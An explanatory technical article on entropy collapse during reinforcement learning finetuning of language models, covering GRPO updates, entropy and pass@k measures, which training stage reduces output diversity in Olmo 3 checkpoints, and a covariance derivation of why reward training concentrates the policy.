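# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning finetuning of language models, and which behaviours it fixes or removes

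## What is reinforcement learning finetuning, and what does entropy measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) finetuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, and each response gets a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use RL finetuning to make chat assistants more helpful and to make models better at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results. The model's outputs usually earn higher rewards after this training but become less varied. Researchers commonly track this loss of variety with entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy to near zero during RL. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a growing body of research that finds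 entropy collapse in models trained on reasoning tasks.

### From base model to RL

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining sets those probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter run on selected material such as mathematics and code. The result is the base model.

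A base model continues text rather than answering. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with the right name, then moves on to state governors, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

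Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the first of those stages. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but it now trains on prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Lambert considers about a million prompts a solid dataset. The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple cross-entropy loss can do this without RL.

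In RL, the model generates the texts it is trained on during training, whereas SFT and ordinary DPO use texts that exist before training starts. The model being trained with RL is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over the next token, and therefore over complete responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training.

The two main kinds of RL finetuning differ in where the reward comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences and then scores the rollouts. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

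*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline from end to end, with all data and intermediate models public. Its mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. Code has to pass test cases, and instruction-following responses have to satisfy every constraint in the prompt. For general chat, another language model grades the response between 0 and 1, so the line between RLHF and RLVR is not sharp. A final-answer check gives a correct result the same reward of 1 whether the method was strange or standard.

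Both kinds of RL commonly pursue the same objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the policy before RL) and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it may not keep the policy's responses varied.

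The order of stages is a convention, and developers depart from it. Ettinger and colleagues train their main reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, but they also run RL directly on the base model to study its effect on its own. RL has also become a larger part of training. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, Lambert puts the RL run at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Several of the 2026 recipes in Lambert's book train a separate specialist for each domain with extensive RL, then distil nine or more of them into a single model.

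### One step of GRPO

Much of the research on entropy collapse uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts from the same prompt.

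A step begins with sampling: for each prompt in a batch, the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. A more recent run in *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) used 8 for each of 128 prompts, which makes 1,024 rollouts per step and about 420,000 over the 410 steps of training. The verifier or reward model then scores every rollout, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages:

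$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the average for the same prompt, in standard deviations. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, even tokens in a false start or unnecessary remark within a correct response.

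Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts with lopsided results. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. Lambert treats this as a bias with some merit, since the only success on a hard prompt may be the most useful rollout in the batch. Ettinger and colleagues only subtract the mean.

Then comes the update. The rule underneath, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, sets it out, is a product of two things: the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. To keep a single batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO borrows clipping from PPO. It tracks the ratio of the token's probability now to its probability when the policy wrote the rollout,

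$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})},$$

and maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

minus the KL penalty if there is one. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops receiving any push once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets the full correction.

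The limit is relative, so rare tokens can gain only a little probability in absolute terms. A token at probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Some developers therefore raise the upper bound alone, to 1.28 in a GRPO variant called DAPO and to 1.3 in *Mind the Domain Gap*. Clipping does nothing on the first gradient step of a batch, because the two policies are identical and every ratio equals 1. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common. *DeepSeekMath* took one, so clipping should hardly have affected that run.

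Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the policy, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another source. The derivation of GRPO assumes on-policy training. Large systems depart from this for speed, because generating rollouts takes far longer than learning from them. In the 32-billion-parameter run of Ettinger and colleagues, 20 machines generated text for 8 training machines, which still spent three quarters of their time waiting. Their system also loads new weights into the generating machines in the middle of a response, so the beginning and end of a long rollout may come from different versions of the policy.

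### Two entropies

"Policy entropy" can mean two things. Token entropy is the uncertainty about the next token. After some text $s$ it is

$$h(s) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\, \log \pi(v \mid s),$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Training systems average this over the positions in each rollout and then over rollouts, and log the result simply as "entropy". Sequence entropy is the uncertainty over whole responses:

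$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A policy that always does the same thing has zero entropy, and one that picks among $N$ options with equal probability has entropy $\log N$.

Sequence entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, whereas the logged figure is their average, so the two can move in opposite directions when response length changes. For example, a policy that writes 1,000 tokens per response at 0.3 nats each has a sequence entropy of 300 nats. If it writes 10,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each after training, its token entropy has fallen by two thirds, but its sequence entropy has more than tripled to 1,000 nats.

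Neither number counts ways of solving a problem. For that, imagine one geometry prompt with three solution routes, all capable of reaching the right answer. Route A uses coordinates, route B similar triangles, and route C an unusual reflection. The policy takes A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. The entropy over routes is

$$-(0.70 \log 0.70 + 0.25 \log 0.25 + 0.05 \log 0.05) \approx 0.75 \text{ nats}.$$

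Raising $e$ to that power gives about 2.1, the effective number of routes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, use the same conversion to count solution strategies in trained models. An even three-way split would give 1.10 nats and exactly 3 routes. If RL moves the policy's probabilities to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the entropy falls to 0.11 nats and the effective number of routes to 1.1. Route C's probability is still above zero. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, practically never outputs an exact zero, so a "lost" behaviour is one that has become too rare to turn up.

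The logged entropy, which is averaged over tokens, might not show any of this. If the policy chooses its route at a single token early in a 1,000-token response, the 0.75 nats of entropy in that choice add only 0.00075 to the average. Two of the three routes could almost disappear without visibly changing the curve. Token entropy can also fall sharply while all three routes remain, if the policy settles on one standard phrasing for every step of each route.

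Yu and colleagues formally split sequence entropy into uncertainty about whether the response will succeed, variety among failures, and variety among successes. They further divide variety among successes into differences of strategy and differences of wording within one strategy, and they treat responses that reach the right answer by invalid steps separately. A fall in total entropy can come from any of these parts. A policy that used to fail in a hundred ways and no longer does has lost a lot of entropy, but this is harmless if its correct responses still split 70/25/5. Losing different wordings mostly affects style. People worry about losing distinct good answers. In the stronger form of this loss, called mode collapse, probability concentrates on one or a few of several equally good kinds of answer. All three losses get called "collapse", and an entropy curve alone doesn't show which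 has occurred.

### pass@k

A more practical way to check whether a model still has its rarer ways of solving a problem is to sample many responses. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, which solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The single-sample success rate varied enormously between problems, and was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three that the paper prints in full.

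Drawing just $k$ samples per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized subsets that contain no correct sample. The estimator is unbiased, unlike the tempting shortcut of measuring the success rate $\hat p$ and computing $1-(1-\hat p)^k$. With one correct sample in 200 and $k = 100$, the estimator gives 0.50 and the shortcut 0.39.

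pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Here are two problems with made-up success rates:

| | Problem 1, success per sample | Problem 2, success per sample | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| After RL | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

After RL, a user who takes the first answer does much better, but one who can check a hundred answers and keep the best does much worse. The model was already certain to solve problem 1 within a hundred tries, and now it almost never solves problem 2. Something like this would happen if route A solved problem 1, only route C solved problem 2, and training made the policy favour A on every problem. Researchers dispute how often real models follow this pattern, and whether it means that RL only reweights what the base model could already do.

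pass@k is not a stand-in for entropy either. Ettinger and colleagues found that their model after DPO had lower entropy than after SFT alone and yet a higher pass@k on competition mathematics. Sampling settings matter too. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, temperature being a setting at generation time that flattens the token probabilities as it rises. A comparison at one fixed temperature can therefore favour one model over another for reasons that have little to do with training.

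### Why the narrowing matters

A model trained by RL learns only from what it samples, so a behaviour that training has made rare gets few chances to recover. At a probability of 0.05, route C appears at least once in about a third of groups of eight rollouts. At 0.005, it appears in about one group in 25. In the other groups, no rollout of route C receives an advantage, so the update cannot reinforce it directly, however good it is. *ExTra* (2026) also proves that if all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient, apart from any KL penalty.

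## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

Since RL usually comes after SFT and DPO, comparing a base model with the final model shows how much variety training removed, but not which stage removed it. To identify the stage, researchers need checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from between the stages. Olmo 3's developers released theirs, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The checkpoints all have 7 billion parameters and were tested on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, story writing and questions about contested values.

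### Three training lines from one base model

The checkpoints come from three training lines that share a base model. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering. It starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then RL. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly. It goes through the same three stages, but its SFT uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model. None of the RL runs had a KL penalty.

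Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from every checkpoint, deleted the reasoning traces and measured how much the final answers differed. Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each response into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad K = 16$$

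A score of 0 means all sixteen responses have the same meaning. The base model averaged 0.32. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss in diversity, and RL restored a little. The final Think model has 62% less semantic diversity than the base model, and someone who compared only those two could easily blame RL, the last and best-known stage. Earlier studies had variously attributed the loss to DPO, the reward step and SFT. Karouzos and colleagues think the stage responsible depends on the training data.

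Instruct SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, which the Instruct row doesn't show. The model therefore first lost 62% of its semantic diversity, then regained 24 points in a second round of SFT on broader data. Karouzos and colleagues put the median recovery at 40% of what the model had lost. DPO then removed 23 points, almost all of what the second round had restored. The recovery shows that narrowing at SFT is at least partly reversible, but not what reversed it, because the second round changed the sources, the format and the mix of tasks at once.

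Narrow SFT data should produce a narrow model, because SFT trains the model to imitate the distribution of its example responses, which has little variety if two related models wrote them all. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested the role of data more directly. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one, two, four or eight solutions per puzzle. The share of all valid solutions that appeared in the model's samples rose steadily, from 47% with one solution to 77% with eight.

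SFT can also narrow a model faster than it improves it. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through twelve epochs (passes over the data) of SFT in a game-playing experiment. It found that most of the narrowing came within the first few epochs and went beyond what the gain in accuracy required.

### Wording and meaning

Wording often became more varied even as meanings converged. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting the distinct runs of one to five tokens across the sixteen responses and dividing by the number expected in random text of the same length. On story prompts, the Think line's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories can share a plot and still use different words. The wording score also drops when a response repeats itself, so a base model that falls into loops will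 score low even if its sixteen stories have nothing in common.

Karouzos and colleagues also report a Vendi Score, the effective number of different responses. It is calculated like the effective number of routes in the geometry example, except that the entropy comes from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. The average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Sixteen responses that all differed slightly, with every pair at a similarity of 0.88, would score 1.9, so the lower average doesn't mean that there were only two ideas per prompt.

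For mathematics in particular, distance between embeddings may reflect phrasing more than method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) draws this distinction, and notes that many training methods meant to preserve diversity rely on likelihood, embedding distance or token overlap. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) instead uses a program to identify which kind of solution each correct response is, and computes

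$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that are of kind $c$. This is the chance that two correct responses, drawn at random, are of different kinds. For the three geometry routes it would fall from 0.445 before RL to 0.039 after. Wrong answers can't inflate it, whereas they can inflate token entropy.

### Fewer errors, or fewer good answers?

Olmo 3 loses some of its variety because it makes fewer mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity over all sixteen responses and again over only the correct ones. If only the first figure falls, training has removed errors, but if both fall, correct answers have become more alike.

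The split depends heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys exact formatting instructions, they attribute 83% of the fall to real narrowing among correct responses. The figure is 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the programming benchmark MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. I would trust this ranking more than the percentages, because calculating the shares directly from their published averages gives higher figures for some tasks (about 65% on MBPP for the final Think model) but the same order. The averages for correct responses also cover different problems for different models, since a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice.

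When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling many responses and taking a vote improves accuracy less. With its reasoning switched off, the final Think model scored about 49% on MATH-Algebra, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and a majority vote over sixteen samples added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the variety of correct answers. The spread of wrong answers probably matters at least as much, because scattered errors rarely outvote a correct answer.

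RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that RL preserves variety, because most of those runs barely improved the model, and a model that has changed little will naturally keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the RL-Zero models scored 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The longer of two RL-Zero runs on code is more informative because it raised accuracy on HumanEval from 18% to 66%. Semantic diversity over all responses held up in that run (0.44, against 0.41 for the base model), but among correct responses it fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

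The study is also limited to one model family at one size and one sampling temperature, 0.6. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, but the lower setting reduced its semantic diversity by only 11%, far less than the losses in the table. A more serious limit is that the study measured only final answers, so two solutions that took different routes in the reasoning trace count as identical if they end in the same short write-up.

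Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers uniform by forcing the Think checkpoints to answer immediately. On most tasks variety hardly changed, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry. They conclude that the loss of variety is encoded in the model's weights. Their summarisation scores fit this conclusion less well. Without reasoning, semantic diversity on Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, although the summaries became much worse.

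### When RL does narrow the model

The classic evidence that RL reduces variety comes from RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled sixteen summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. A third measure, of how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

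Kirk and colleagues also compared first summaries across different posts. The RLHF model was again less varied than the SFT model, but the difference was much smaller. Picking the best of sixteen SFT summaries with the same reward model did not cause this drop in measured variety of wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain it. Early tests on instruction following found no clear effect on diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts. Because the comparison starts from the SFT model, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, another early study, examined the stages separately and found that SFT and reward-based training affect token predictions and whole responses differently.

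In Olmo 3's Instruct line, RL reduced semantic diversity on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. The next-largest loss at the RL stage, in either the Instruct or the Think line, was 12%. Removing errors explains little of the GSM8K loss, since accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% while diversity among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. GSM8K alone accounts for more than half of the Instruct line's average loss at RL.

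Results from the previous generation, Olmo 2, also differ from those of the Think line. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage of the 7B model's training, including RL, on two sets of open-ended prompts. It measured diversity by how unpredictable each new response was to a language model that had the earlier ones in its context. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost no further diversity during RL because so little was left after SFT. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it by running the same RL on a more diverse and a less diverse version of one model.

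### Where in a solution the narrowing sits

Zhou and Li trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model with PPO on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. By step 50, the model had learned the answer format, and 320 samples per puzzle covered 34% of all valid solutions. By step 275, single-sample accuracy had risen from 5% to 29%, but coverage had dropped to 11%. Coverage also halved on the puzzles that the model could solve at both steps. In a separate GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of the model, coverage fell from 47% to 27%.

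Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening: the first number and the first operator, such as "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through opening $b$ is then

$$P(\text{solve via } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid b).$$

A model may stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. One experiment separated these causes by measuring the probability the policy assigned to each token of a solver's valid solutions, early and late in training. In the PPO run, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats up to the first operator and by 0.28 nats after it. On average, this made each opening token about 90 times less likely and each later token about 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO run showed a similar imbalance, with drops of 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

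They then supplied the opening themselves, with a prefix like "Let me try: 4 *". The late PPO model completed a valid solution from the chosen opening 21% of the time, up from 2% without the prefix. Some 28 openings had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these openings, the late model succeeded 53% of the time, slightly more often than the step-50 model, so it could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own.

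Countdown is an easy test of this argument because only six to ten tokens remain after the opening. Longer mathematics problems leave more room for mistakes, so Zhou and Li gave RL-trained models first calculations that the base model had used but they no longer produced. The models still reached the correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

The early narrowing also appears on ordinary mathematics. RL applied directly to Qwen2.5 base models lowered the entropy of the first calculation by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion. On a GSM8K problem about how many cookies a man baked last year, the 7B base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. None of the RL model's 64 solutions did, and 53 of them set up the same algebraic equation. Something similar happened to route C in the geometry example.

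In Olmo 3, by contrast, Zhou and Li measured first-calculation entropies of 1.19 nats after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RL, while single-sample accuracy rose from 45% to 61%. These entropies measure variety in the reasoning rather than in the final answers, and they too suggest that RL removed little variety in this pipeline. RL straight from the base model on a narrow task seems to carry a greater risk of losing variety, although Olmo's RL-Zero runs show that the loss isn't always large.

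Prompting the late PPO model for a different valid method recovered few of the lost solutions, raising coverage on held-out puzzles only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Blending the weights of layers 20–28 with their step-50 values raised coverage to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

### Default views and views on request

A model that favours one kind of answer may still give another when a user asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's ordinary responses concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which the model becomes less able to adopt another perspective when instructed to.

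The training data were multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one answer for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. Each run trained a model towards one side of one difference, and the runs covered both sides of six differences. The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. They became harder to steer as training continued, and eventually they often picked the trained side even when the prompt told them to follow the other. Both effects spread to topics absent from training and, more slowly, to answers in the models' own words. DPO and RLHF also produced both effects, so this kind of narrowing is not unique to RL.

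When steering failed, the model usually could not identify which answer matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the view but did not follow it. Further finetuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, and say that it does not represent deployed models, which are trained on many objectives at once. Their result shows that finetuning can reduce steerability, and that measuring only default answers would miss this loss.

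### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so users recover less variety than one might hope by consulting several. The study put 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1–0.2. Average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models gave an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page.

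In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained, but neither team collected human answers that would show how much similarity is normal.

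When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed one prominent example, a request for a metaphor about time, they still found that most responses used the same metaphor. Fifteen newer models compared time to a river in 80% of 750 responses. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, but in the responses they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, 90% used rivers and only 3% used weaving.

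Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from shared data or from training on other models' outputs. They did not compare training stages, so we can't tell from their results whether RL contributed to it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, so the models could still produce at least some of the missing answers.

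## Why does training on reward lower entropy?

Entropy tends to fall during RL training unless developers act to maintain it, even though the usual objective has no term that discourages variety. The main reason is that the policy's most probable choices are usually also its better ones, so training on reward makes them even more probable and concentrates the distribution. Entropy can rise when an improbable choice is correct, but this happens less often, and the effect is weaker because the policy seldom samples that choice.

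*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula, adapting a derivation by Jiacai Liu. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that reduces to the same formula under simplifying assumptions.

### The covariance result

Consider one position in a response, where the policy is about to choose a token. Softmax computes the probability of each token $a$ from its raw score $z_a$, called a logit:

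$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_a$. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so a token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average:

$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\,(\delta_a - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\delta_b$$

For small changes in probability, the token entropy $h = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ changes by $-\sum_a \Delta\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a) + 1)$. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the expression for $\Delta\pi(a)$ gives

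$$\Delta h \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,(\delta_a - \bar\delta)\log\pi(a) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \delta_a\big).$$

When an update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This holds for any small update to the logits, whatever its source.

RL determines what the changes $\delta_a$ are. If $r(a)$ is the average reward of responses that continue with token $a$, the expected reward from this position is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. Its slope with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi(a)$ times the difference between $r(a)$ and the expected reward. That difference is the advantage $A(a)$, here without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes each logit by

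$$\delta_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a),$$

and the change in entropy is

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \pi(a)\,A(a)\big).$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so it learns more often about tokens that it samples often.

We can illustrate this with the three geometry routes by treating the route as a single choice with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If only route A now reaches the right answer, for a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.70, so A has an advantage of 0.30 and the other two each have −0.70. Multiplying each advantage by its route's probability and by η gives logit changes of 0.21η, −0.175η and −0.035η. The log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00, and their covariance with the logit changes is 0.089η, so entropy falls by about 0.089η. The table repeats the calculation for other sets of correct routes,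 with every change in units of η.

| Correct routes | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | +0.210 | −0.175 | −0.035 | −0.089 |
| B only | −0.175 | +0.188 | −0.013 | +0.076 |
| C only | −0.035 | −0.013 | +0.048 | +0.013 |
| A and B | +0.035 | +0.013 | −0.048 | −0.013 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy rises when only B or only C is correct, because training moves probability away from A, the most likely route. The rise for C is small despite its advantage of 0.95, because the policy takes C only once in twenty attempts. C's logit gains less than a quarter of what A's gains when only A is correct. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the C row by about 4.6 and the A row by about 2.2, but it doesn't change any sign.

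Such a rise is also temporary. If C is the only correct route, entropy rises while C's probability catches up with the others, then falls once C is the most likely route. When exactly one choice is correct, the policy with the highest expected reward always makes that choice, so its entropy is zero.

### Is the covariance really positive?

Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using only fresh rollouts and no clipping. They treated each whole response as a single choice and computed the covariance within each group of rollouts. The covariance was large and positive early in training, when entropy fell fastest. Later it settled at a lower level but stayed positive, and entropy kept falling slowly.

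The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, as expected, because on a hard prompt the policy's most probable responses aren't reliably better than its others. The evidence that the covariance matches the entropy change is two curves with similar shapes, although the abstract calls the match exact. Cui and colleagues also divided each response's log-probability by the response's length. The check therefore supports the predicted direction and timing of the fall in entropy more than its size.

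A small number of tokens has a disproportionate effect on entropy. For each token in the first training step, Cui and colleagues multiplied two deviations from the batch average, one in log-probability and one in advantage. The mean product was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. The products for the top 0.2% add up to about twice the net total, which is small because large positive and negative products cancel. This measure is only a rough proxy for the covariance in the theorem, because it compares each token with the rest of the batch rather than with the alternatives at the same position. Still, Cui and colleagues changed the whole entropy curve by restraining updates on between 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens.

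### Why the favourite gains on an equally good rival

When A and B are both correct, they have the same advantage, 0.05. But the policy samples A more often, so A's logit rises by 0.035η and B's by only 0.0125η. B's rise is below the probability-weighted average of 0.025η, so B's probability falls by 0.0032η even though every rollout that used it earned the full reward. A's probability rises by 0.0068η, and nearly half of that comes from B.

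Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this effect for any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ under continuous training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

If the advantages are equal and positive, the gap in probability between the more probable outcome and the less probable one widens. Expected reward in the example is the probability of A plus the probability of B, so a policy that gives A 95% and B 0% scores the same as one that gives A 70% and B 25%. The ordinary gradient still moves the policy towards the first.

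Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and exponential, but it is slower than exponential when rewards are equal. A and B share the same advantage, which equals the probability of the wrong route C and so shrinks as training succeeds. In a numerical solution of the equation, starting from probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C, A goes from 2.8 times as likely as B to about 6.5 times as likely by the time C has fallen to 0.005 and B to 0.13. The next tenfold fall in C takes about nine times as long, so B keeps losing probability, but ever more slowly. In practice the drift on a prompt may stop, because the policy gets no gradient from groups in which every rollout is correct.

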